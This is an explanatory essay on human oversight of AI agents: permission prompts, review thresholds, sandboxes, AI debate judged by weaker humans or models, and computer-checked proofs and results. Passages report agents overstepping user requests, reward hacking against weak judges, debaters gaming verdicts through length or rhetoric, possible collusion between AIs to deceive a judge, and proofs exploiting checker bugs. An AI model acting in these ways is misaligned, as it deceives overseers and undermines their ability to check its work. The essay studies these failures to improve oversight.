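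Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own projects. The automated check also performs worse on subtler cases. In earlier tests, it missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions where the agent had overstepped, usually because it misjudged what the user had agreed to. Anthropic made the check the default for many users in August 2026, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

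Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor result, because they missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early on. The content of the prompt probably matters too. Even a programmer can find a command hard to interpret, whereas a plan is easier to judge, and Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see. But many of those rejections may be matters of taste, so they don't show that users would notice a dangerous plan.

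Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping, with each action described in plain language. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of those seven. They may have welcomed some of the overreaching actions they allowed, since 88 per cent let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. But about a third let it read their bank transactions.

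### Measuring the reviewer before deployment

If a reviewer's success rate varies this much, an organisation should know it before relying on her. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose testing the agent and the human review as one system. Their method, from the AI company Scale AI, starts with a target, such as getting 76 per cent of cases right. The organisation then takes four steps:

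1. It runs the agent on cases with known answers and records whether each answer is right and how confident the agent says it is.
2. It uses some of the cases to choose the cheapest review rule that meets the target. The rule might send a person every case in which the agent's confidence is below 85 per cent.
3. It freezes the rule and tests it on the remaining cases.
4. It deploys the agent under that rule only if the test gives statistical confidence that the system meets the target. An average just above the target is not enough.

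Let the agent handle a share *c* of cases alone and get a share *a* of those right. Reviewers handle the rest and get a share *r* of them right. The reliability of the whole system is

$$R=c\,a+(1-c)\,r$$

Suppose an agent handles 70 per cent of cases alone, gets 80 per cent of them right, and sends the harder cases to human reviewers. The agent would get only 55 per cent of those harder cases right, so its overall accuracy without review would be 72.5 per cent. With review, overall accuracy rises to 83 per cent if the reviewers get 90 per cent of the harder cases right, but falls to 71 per cent if they get only 50 per cent right, much as a doctor's overrides can make a good diagnostic system worse.

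Chatrath and colleagues tested the method on 16 AI systems and 750 questions about medical records, such as whether an intensive care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 72.8 per cent right and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5 per cent. To meet the 76 per cent target, people would have to review 39.2 per cent of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6 per cent of Sonnet 5's. Two agents with similar accuracy can therefore need very different amounts of human review, depending on how well their stated confidence predicts their mistakes.

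However, the study did not measure reviewers' performance. It assumed that they would get 90 per cent of their cases right, so no review rule could have raised reliability above 90 per cent. That assumption is in doubt when the agent outperforms its reviewers, especially as they receive the cases the agent is least sure about. An organisation using the method can instead measure its reviewers' success rate. The method also calculates the lowest success rate at which a rule would still pass, which the organisation can use as a standard for testing its staff.

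The medical questions were also simpler to supervise than the insurance claim, because a person checked the agent's answers only once, after it had finished. If the mother corrects the claim form halfway through, she changes the steps that follow. To test a rule for reviewing work in progress, an organisation has to run or simulate the whole task with the reviewer taking part.

### Control and oversight at agent speed

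In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight, though laws often call both "human oversight". Control means practical measures taken before or during an action to prevent failures. Oversight means policy and governance, together with checks after the action that detect failures, correct them or discourage new ones. Approving an agent's next step is therefore control, while an appeal is oversight because it corrects an earlier decision.

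People can control an action as it happens only if they have time to understand it and react before it does harm. Agents seldom leave enough time for this. At 33 seconds each, the typical time volunteers took with the linked display, one person would need more than six and a half hours to review the 720 requests in OpenAI's sample. More reviewers could share the work, but they might still not understand what they were approving. Manheim and Homewood give the example of AI-written changes to complex software, which people can test but cannot usefully judge as they happen.

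People can set limits on an agent in advance, however fast it acts, because software can enforce a spending limit or block access to a folder. They can also oversee it afterwards, as long as somebody can detect a failure and undo it. Banks, for example, can sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment they discover later. The developers had largely come to work this way themselves, setting limits beforehand, testing and reviewing afterwards, and watching little in between.

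### Irreversible actions, delays and limits

An agent could ask for approval only when an action is hard to undo. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. It blocks the most dangerous, allows the safest and sends the rest to a person. Claude Code's auto mode similarly lets the agent edit files within a project without a check, because developers can restore earlier versions. People already seem inclined to work this way. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6 per cent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

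The mother would then face perhaps two requests instead of 240, and could spend ten minutes on each. But the sorting can go wrong. Selecting "gradual" on a draft form is easy to undo, so it would pass the gate without her approval, even though it led to the low offer. Even with ten minutes, she may also be unable to tell whether £2,000 is fair. She would have less to review, but to close the competence gap she would still need help such as the repair quote or advice from someone who knows insurance.

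A delay could give her time to get it. The agent might wait 48 hours before accepting an offer, so that an adviser or a second AI can examine the claim while the decision is still reversible. This suits payments, deletions and signed agreements. It is pointless if nobody looks during the delay, and it makes a family without a working kitchen wait longer.

The mother could also limit what the agent can access. She might let it read one email folder and draft the form, but not submit or sign anything. In OpenAI's sample, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without asking permission. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 per cent, but notes that a sandbox protects people only if someone has set it up correctly.

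Users often loosen limits or avoid setting them. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's staff had given Codex standing permission to run any command beginning with "python", which covers almost any program. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In Yan's experiment, one group could set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Its members chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the actions the agent asked about that they hadn't requested. The share of unrequested actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who decided on every action individually. Firm limits may therefore have to come from the provider's default settings.

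An agent can cause harm even within firm limits. If it can only draft the form, it can still make a mistake, and the mother may sign the form without noticing. She would then need the insurer to reopen the claim. The insurer could do that without examining 240 actions, because the plumber can confirm that the pipe burst suddenly.

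## Debate experiments: a weaker judge helped by competing AIs

The mother with the flooded kitchen could ask a second AI whether £2,000 was a fair offer, but if she cannot judge her agent's work, she may not be able to judge the second AI's opinion either. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs. The usual approach is to give the weaker judge help from AI. In the paper's experiments, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did much better than either the people or the assistant alone.

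*Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several ways AI can help a weaker judge, including by criticising its own answers. Debate is the closest of these to an appeal. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either decides which is right.

### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI on questions that people cannot judge directly. It has four steps:

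1. Two AIs receive the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, defending their own answer and attacking the other's.
3. A person reads the exchange and picks the AI that gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so both AIs learn to argue in whatever way wins.

Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. One AI answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first AI objects that the person's new passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Even if the person knew nothing about express passports, they can tell whether two weeks is soon enough. The debate follows only the point on which the AIs disagree, so it doesn't have to compare the beaches, weather and everything else about the two places.

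In theory, this lets a judge catch errors in work far beyond her own ability. Suppose one AI states how many prime numbers there are below a trillion, and the judge cannot count them. The AI must also state how many fall in the lower half of that range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opposing AI points to that half. The first AI must then split that half in the same way. After about 40 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

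Irving and colleagues express the general idea in the notation of complexity theory. Let *q* be the question, *x* the first AI's argument, *y* the opponent's reply and *H* the judge's verdict. The first AI deserves to win a short debate if

$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

In words, it has an argument that convinces the judge whatever the other side replies. Each extra round adds another "there is" or "for every" and lets the same judge settle harder questions.

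Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A false answer has at least one flaw, and an opponent needs to expose only one. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) makes the milder claim that the side in the right will generally have more and better arguments.

The claim can fail in several ways. An opponent may be unable to find the flaw in a long, tangled argument, so an argument that goes unrefuted may still be wrong. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) suggests watching for such "obfuscated arguments" on harder questions. Defending the truth may also take too much computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the original theory assumed the honest side had an unrealistic amount of it, and they designed a version in which that side needs far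 less. Finally, an AI may believe a false answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that AIs argue more persuasively for positions that match their beliefs, so a mistaken AI might defend its mistake better than the truth.

The judge also has to recognise a flaw when someone points it out, and have some evidence that neither side can fake. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two AIs argue about whether a coin came up heads. The debate is useless if the judge never sees the coin.

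### Judges who could not read the story

The best-known positive result is from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Judges chose between a right and a wrong answer to questions about science-fiction stories they were not allowed to read. Two copies of a language model that had the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds. They could quote the story, and software marked each quotation as genuine or not. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

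| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

AI judges became more accurate when the researchers made both debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when they made the lone adviser more persuasive. In the debates, the debater with the right answer gained more from the change. This supports the claim that lies are harder to defend than the truth, at least when an opponent can challenge them.

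But the judges were weaker only because they hadn't read the story. They could presumably have answered most of the questions if they had, and a genuine quotation is often enough to settle what happened in it. A caseworker facing a highly capable system may have read the whole file and still judge it less well than the system does.

### When the judge can see everything

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science, with weaker AI models as judges. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on all nine sets. When the debaters had an article that the judges could not see, the judges also did better with debate than without help, but they did better still when they could read the article themselves. When nothing was hidden, debate gave them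 little or no advantage over answering without help.

When an AI chose which answer to defend and chose wrongly, judges caught the error much more often if it debated an opposing AI than if it advised them alone. But with an opponent, judges also rejected somewhat more of the AI's right answers. In the formula for a doctor's overrides, adding an opponent therefore raised both *d* and *f*.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes as the gap between overseer and system grows. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated *E* beats an opponent rated *E′* with probability

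$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E'-E)/400}}$$

so a player rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven. The researchers had AI models play four oversight games, fitted curves to the results and used them to predict what would happen with a 400-point gap in general ability. They even allowed for a chain of overseers, in which each model supervises a slightly stronger one. Debate had the highest predicted success rate, 51.7 per cent, compared with 10.0 per cent for finding sabotage hidden in computer code. But a judge who tossed a coin would get 50 per cent in a debate, so at that gap it would add almost nothing.

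The models in that study are old, and the 51.7 per cent is a prediction from fitted curves. More encouragingly, a debate judge's success rose with its general ability, while stronger debaters were no better at fooling it. So it may be worth improving the judge even when the debaters will always be more capable.

### What has to be true for debate to help

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that the size of the gap in ability between the debaters and the judge doesn't decide whether debate works. In its experiments, one AI proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judged whether it was right. The judge could see everything. Debate clearly beat a lone adviser for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. It helped when Gemini 3 Flash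 judged Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, although Flash could solve only 12.5 per cent of the logic puzzles and Pro could solve 62.5 per cent.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections for itself. For example, a critic might say that a program fails when the input is zero, and the judge can work through that case. In one unsuccessful pair, having a critic made the judge check less, which resembles automation bias in people. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, the judge had done its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent without a critic but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one.

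After a single critique, further rounds of argument changed almost no verdicts, as Kenton and colleagues also found in 2024. Where debate helped, the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more right ones, which is what a reviewer needs when the system is usually right.

Debate can also keep a judge useful during training, when an AI has thousands of chances to learn what fools the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic to oppose it, the trained model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the trained model's best accuracy was about 2 points higher. However, in early runs with no word limit, the critic learned to write longer and longer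 objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this.

### People as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on people without hiding any text from them. Each participant chose which of two statements about an unfamiliar development in science or technology was true. About half started with a mistaken belief about the topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Participants then read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

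Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. A single adviser did not help; accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Even with debate, accuracy was close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing and well below the 88 per cent in the science-fiction experiment. People who were at least 85 per cent sure after the debate were right 75 per cent of the time, but they made up only 28 per cent of the sample.

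When the researchers combined the votes of several people who had read a debate separately, accuracy rose from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent. Discussing the case together afterwards did not raise it further. If these results carry over to appeals, panel members should probably vote before they discuss a case.

How the AIs argue also affects the verdict. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and decide which suspect was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical tactic: extra length, professional-sounding jargon, logical fallacies, or an opening designed to anchor the reader's judgement. With the facts of the story unchanged, the tactics moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit.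 The researchers kept only debates where a tactic had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary use of jargon may matter less. However, training an AI to win debates would also select for tactics that work.

### Seeing the AI's answer when the AI is unsure

If debate is too elaborate, an institution could show its reviewers the AI's answer and send them only the cases where its confidence is low. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this with more than 420 people and 1,886 questions, on subjects from general knowledge to spotting deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 68.9 per cent right, and the majority answer of the people who tried each question was right 49.9 per cent of the time. The best rule for choosing between the two reached 69.3 per cent, a gain that could be chance. The people were right and the AI wrong in only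 8.9 per cent of cases, and the AI's stated confidence was a poor guide to which cases those were, and no guide at all on the questions about deception.

The researchers then used the questions on which the AI was least confident, where human judgement should matter most. They showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the AI's own 37.7 per cent. But most of the improvement came from people adopting the AI's correct answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller rise was not statistically significant.

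People's accuracy on the AI's errors did not fall, so the study doesn't show that seeing the answers made them worse overall. But the help was weakest in those cases, where they most needed to disagree. The researchers also found individual cases in which people accepted a wrong suggestion as a shortcut, especially when checking it was tedious. People tended to settle on the first answer they saw and discount the second, even when the second was right.

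This is a concern for appeals, because an adjudicator normally sees the agency's decision before the claimant's objection. Showing two answers side by side also differs from a debate, because neither explanation attacks the other. An opponent that says exactly what is wrong with the first answer might do more to persuade the reviewer to reject it.

### Two AIs at a benefit appeal

Suppose the man with the bad back appeals against the refusal of his disability benefit. He and the agency each have an AI advocate, and a human adjudicator decides the case. His medical file is 600 pages long.

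The agency's AI says the man can do desk work, citing a doctor's report that he can sit for six hours a day. The man's AI replies that the report is older than his operation, and that his surgeon later set a limit of two hours. The agency's AI points out that the surgeon's limit was for six weeks. The man's AI then cites a physiotherapist's note, written five months after the operation, that repeats the limit. The adjudicator may be much worse than either AI at assessing back injuries, but she can check the note and its date and see that the refusal relied on outdated evidence.

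The experiments are most encouraging in this situation. She is allowed to read the file but doesn't have enough time, so she is in much the same position as the judges who couldn't read the story. The software that marked genuine quotations would be just as useful here, because she could ignore any claim without a verified page number. An AI advocate could also ask the man questions and find evidence missing from the file. Claimants who cannot afford a lawyer would gain the most.

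The adjudicator gains much less from the debate if both AIs agree on every document and dispute only whether his pain would keep him from working full time. No document settles that, so her verdict may depend on which AI argues better. She should be able to say that the debate did not help her and ask for a medical examination instead of picking a winner.

Professional training won't necessarily protect a human reviewer from rhetoric. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, cites experiments in which professional judges were susceptible to anchoring, framing and confirmation bias. It also cites studies of asylum cases in which judges' decisions differed enormously even though courts had assigned the cases at random.

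An agency might therefore want an AI adjudicator as well. *Judge AI* (2026) reports that a language model followed the law more accurately than human judges who decided the same cases. But its decisions resembled those of students, and the paper leaves open whether that made it a better judge. Debate may not help an AI adjudicator either. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, it raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, which could be due to chance. Three AIs would also be deciding the man's case between them, and they might share the same weaknesses.

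A debate can do harm even when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show mathematically that a debater can often win in many ways and choose the one that also serves another aim. The agency's AI could win a sound case with accurate facts, but select facts that make the adjudicator more suspicious of back pain in general, which would hurt the next claimant who has it.

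### If one side has the better AI

In most debate experiments, the two sides are copies of the same model. In a real appeal, the agency might have a newer model than the person appealing, or pay for more computing time. Khan and colleagues found that the choice of model affected a debater's persuasiveness more than anything else they varied.

The Elo formula, applied here to invented numbers, shows how much this could matter. Suppose being right is worth 100 rating points to a debater. If both sides use the same model, the side that is right wins 64 per cent of the time. If the agency's model is 200 points stronger, a man with a good case wins only 36 per cent of the time. If the man's model is 200 points stronger, he wins 64 per cent of the time with a bad case. So even if debate favours the truth when the models are equal, a large enough gap between them can outweigh the advantage of being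 right.

Khan and colleagues dealt with this by having each pair of debaters argue both sides of a question and averaging the results. An appeals office could similarly rerun the debate after the hearing, using the same written record but with the two models swapped. If the man's case wins both times, its merits probably decided the outcome. If the side with the stronger model wins both times, the adjudicator knows she has been comparing models, and she should go back to the documents.

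### If both AIs share a blind spot

Giving both sides the same model would solve the problem of unequal strength but make them more likely to share the same mistakes. Suppose the legal test is whether a claimant can work regularly, week after week, and both AIs misread it as whether he can work on an average day. The man has three good days a week and can hardly get up on the others. His AI never argues that he can't work regularly, which would win the case. It argues about the doctor's report instead, and loses. The adjudicator sees a vigorous debate and has no reason to suspect that an argument is missing.

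Elasky and colleagues give some reason to worry about this. When their critics made mistakes, they usually endorsed wrong solutions rather than inventing objections to right ones. Where debate worked, the judge was about as accurate as the critic, so the judge usually missed what the critic missed.

The man's advocate, like a doctor who checks a diagnostic AI, helps most if it makes different mistakes from the agency's AI. If it makes most of the same mistakes, most of the people the agency wrongly refused would lose an appeal that looked fair.

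Models from different developers would probably share fewer blind spots, though they may have learned from much of the same text. The agency should also not supply the man's advocate. Engels and colleagues note that advanced AIs might cooperate to deceive a judge instead of competing. An agency that configures both advocates could unintentionally produce a milder version of this, for instance by telling both to keep hearings short.

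A human adviser, such as someone from a benefits charity, could also help. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, people recognised patterns from everyday fraud and so caught some deceptions that the AI missed, while the AI was better at technical threats. Such cases were rare, and an adviser who saw the AI's argument before reading each file would probably miss many of them. She might do better to talk to the man before she sees what either AI has written. If she asks him to describe an ordinary week, he will tell her about the days when he can't get up.

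## Computer-checked proofs and reproduced results: verifying what the checker could not have found

In a debate, a judge usually learns about an error only if one of the AIs points it out, so a mistake that both AIs share can go unnoticed. Some answers can be tested without an opponent. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while with pencil and paper, but if someone suggests 89 and 97, a single multiplication confirms the answer. A checkable answer, like this one, is hard to find but can be tested by someone who could not have found it. The person doing the multiplication doesn't need to be good at factorising or to trust whoever suggested the numbers.

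### How a proof assistant works

Long mathematical proofs used to be hard to check. Specialists could spend months reading one and still miss a mistake. A proof assistant is software that lets a computer do the checking. Lean, which many recent AI results in mathematics use, works roughly like this:

1. Someone writes the theorem's statement in Lean's formal language, with definitions of everything it mentions.
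2. A person or an AI writes a proof, often using commands that tell Lean to simplify an expression or try a standard method. Lean expands these into a complete formal argument.
3. A small program, the kernel, checks that every step of the argument follows from fixed logical rules. If one doesn't, the kernel rejects the proof.

The software in the second step doesn't have to be simple or reliable, because the kernel rejects any faulty proof that the software produces. Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, stresses in *The State of Lean* (2026) that the trusted kernel is small and that other programs can check the same proofs independently.

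An author can leave a gap in a Lean proof by writing "sorry" in place of a step. According to *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*, from a university course, the gap leaves a trace in the finished proof, so a command that lists the proof's assumptions will reveal it. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* asks anyone announcing a proof to confirm that Lean has checked the main theorem and that the proof assumes only Lean's standard axioms.

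Formal proofs were extremely tedious to write until very recently, according to *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026). AI now writes proofs too long for anyone to read. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's own computer ran out of memory checking it, so Anthropic lent him a 96-core machine.

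### The Fourier transform proof

The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a recorded sound, into its frequencies. Since 1965 the standard fast method has needed about *N* log *N* operations for *N* samples. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI proved that the true minimum in the standard theoretical model is lower. The model is a circuit in which each gate multiplies two earlier values by constants and adds the results, and the cost *C*(*N*) is the smallest number of gates that computes the transform. As Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains, the theorem gives a lower and an upper bound:

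$$a\,N\sqrt{\log N}\;\le\; C(N)\;\le\; b_\varepsilon\,N(\log N)^{1/2+\varepsilon}$$

Here *ε* can be any positive number, however small, and *a* and *b* are constants. The written proof is 41 pages long and relies on theory from a companion paper.

Within a day, a blogger who writes as Ikesan had rebuilt the formal proof on an Apple computer, which took about four hours. The rebuild showed no unfinished steps or added axioms. It also included a test of the check itself, much like planting an error to see whether a reviewer notices. When the exponent in the statement was changed from 1/2 to 1/3, the check failed, as it should. Ikesan did not need to follow the 41 pages to do any of this.

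People still had to judge whether the formal statement matched the paper's claim. This was fairly easy because the statement is short. It defines a gate, the cost of a circuit and the Fourier transform, and Maier found that it matched the paper. The formal proof leaves out the paper's conclusion about multiplying polynomials, so anyone relying on that conclusion has to read the ordinary proof.

Someone also had to work out that the theorem means very little for phones and hospital scanners for now, because the theorem's model ignores the time spent moving data and using memory, which is most of the running time in practice. Maier estimates that even a perfect program would run at most four or five times faster on a million samples, ignoring constant factors, because the log *N* factor would shrink only from about 20 to its square root.

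### When the formal statement is wrong

Xena gives an example of a formal statement that looks right but is wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean leaves out "positive", which makes the statement false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless, since the kernel would reject any proof of a false statement. A mistake that made the theorem trivially true would be worse, because the kernel would accept the proof.

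The formal statement may also be correct but cover less than readers assume. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena counts 290 results with Lean code. For around 38, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the release, says OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted over a sign error.

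Checking the statement can itself take expertise. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry in algebra. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. So there is still a competence gap, but it is smaller, because experts have to read 5,600 lines instead of more than 250,000, and once they have checked a definition, every later proof can use it.

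Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not correspond to the written proof that came with it. They also prove that no program can reliably resolve every ambiguity when it translates mathematical prose into Lean. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is proved even if the two proofs differ. But a mathematician who reads the written proof to learn why the theorem is true may be studying an argument that nobody has checked. An AI's unfaithful explanation of a loan refusal creates much the same problem.

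The kernel can also be wrong. According to release notes from Lean (2026), a bug let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. The developers fixed it in July 2026. A separately written checker, nanoda, did not have that bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered the bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and a different bug in nanoda. This matters more when an AI writes the proofs, because training that rewards accepted proofs also rewards finding holes in the checker. A second checker still helps, since a false proof then has to get through both.

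### Recovering the elliptic-curve seeds

A result can also be checked without a formal proof. Much of the web relies on digital signatures that use a few standard elliptic curves, mathematical objects built from published numbers called seeds. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) explains that the US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds for a standard adopted in 2000 without saying where they came from. Some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until one produced a curve it could break. The usual, more innocent story was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made the seeds from a joke sentence that he later forgot.

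In October 2026, an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the sentence. The model solved it in under 30 minutes, according to *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026). The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started with the current time, and there was no sentence.

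The answer is easy to test. Valsorda had offered the bounty three years earlier and had not found the answer himself, but he checked the result with his own version of the procedure before accepting it (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). Starting the generator with the time 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997 and splitting its output into 20-byte blocks gives the published seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, as the 1,842nd block. A chance match of 20 bytes is so unlikely that a reviewer can accept the result without knowing how Claude found the time.

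The match alone doesn't rule out a backdoor. The procedure also produces roughly twice as many acceptable seeds as the standard published, and Valsorda could not explain why half were missing. So he calculated how many options the NSA could have had. Even if it could pick any second in 1997 and 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable curves each time, it had barely 30 bits of freedom, or about a billion options. A known method for choosing a weak curve would have needed 70 bits, about a trillion times as many. This argument is convincing, but readers have to follow the reasoning to check it, while they can check the match by running a program.

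### Marking a better physicist against an answer key

TheoPhysEval grades answers to physics problems against an expert's own solution. Chandra and colleagues asked experts for problems whose solutions were "simple to verify but difficult to guess". Where an answer was a formula, they usually had the AI work out its value for particular inputs, so that they could compare numbers. If the expert had made a subtle mistake, a right answer would be marked wrong.

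The physicists first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's right answers wrong because they had no test independent of their own work. By contrast, anyone can check that 89 and 97 are factors of 8,633 by multiplying them, without having factorised the number correctly beforehand.

The same thing has happened on a larger scale. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited widely used tests of AI. On four of them, they checked the 250 questions where every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. The model was at fault on 12. The question or the reference answer was defective on 143, and the grading was wrong on the other 95. In one case the software gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6*P*/18. Some of the defective questions were ambiguous and had no single right answer, so the model wasn't right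 on all 143. Still, a reviewer who trusted the marking would have wrongly blamed the model on about 95 per cent of the 250 questions.

A physicist can get closer to an independent check by trying a formula on a simple case with a known answer, or by simulating the system on a computer. But *PHYRD* (2026), another set of physics problems for AI, notes that a matching number doesn't show that the argument behind it is valid. When models could use computational tools, their calculation errors fell substantially, but their conceptual errors stayed about the same.

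### Which decisions about people have a check

An accurate check easily meets the override condition. Suppose it catches 99 per cent of a system's errors and wrongly rejects one right answer in 10,000. The ratio *d*/*f* is 9,900, so acting on the check improves accuracy until the system is right about 99.99 per cent of the time. A doctor with a ratio of 5 stopped helping once the system was right about 83 per cent of the time.

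Most decisions about people have some parts that anyone can recompute and others that nobody can:

| Decision | What anyone can recompute | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of a benefit | The total, from the rules and agreed facts | Whether a cost was "reasonable" |
| Fraud flag from matched records | Whether the names and birth dates agree | Whether both records belong to the same person |
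| Penalty for a late form | Whether it arrived after the deadline | Whether illness was a good excuse |
| Bail | The risk score, from its inputs | Whether the defendant is dangerous |
| Promotion | Whether a candidate has the required licence | Who deserves the job |
| Where a child should live | The distance from each parent's home to school | What is in the child's best interests |

Recomputing a defendant's risk score, as the Houston teachers wanted to do with their own scores, can show only that the calculation was correct, not whether he is dangerous. He can't disprove the prediction from jail, just as an evicted tenant can't disprove one after eviction. Merit depends partly on what the employer wants, so two honest employers can rank the same candidates differently. A court that sends a child to live with her mother never sees how she would have done with her father. Better AI might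 make wiser choices in all these cases, but it wouldn't give a weaker reviewer a way to check them.

It can be easier to check that a file contains evidence than that it doesn't. If an AI cites a surgeon's letter on page 412 of a 600-page file in support of a disability claim, a caseworker can turn to that page. If the AI reports that nothing in the file supports the claim, she has to read all 600 pages to check, and might still miss the letter. An agency could therefore let AI search for evidence in a claimant's favour with fairly little supervision, but should be more careful about refusing a claim because the AI found none.

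### A benefit calculation with a certificate

Suppose an invented benefit pays £200 a week, plus £50 for each child who lives with the claimant at least half the week. The office ignores the first £80 of weekly earnings and any reasonable childcare costs, then reduces the benefit by 60p for every remaining £1. If *k* is the number of children, *E* the weekly earnings and *c* the reasonable childcare costs, the award is

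$$A=200+50k-0.6\,\max(0,\;E-80-c)$$

A woman with two children earns £260 a week and pays £70 for childcare. An AI reads her file, finds the childcare invoice and works out her award. With the result, it produces a certificate that lists the rule and the evidence behind each step:

| Step | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Basic amount | None needed | £200 |
| £50 for each child | School records for two children | £100 |
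| Earnings above £80 | Payslip for £260 | £180 |
| Less reasonable childcare | Invoice for £70, accepted by an officer | £110 |
| Reduction at 60p per £1 | Previous line | £66 |
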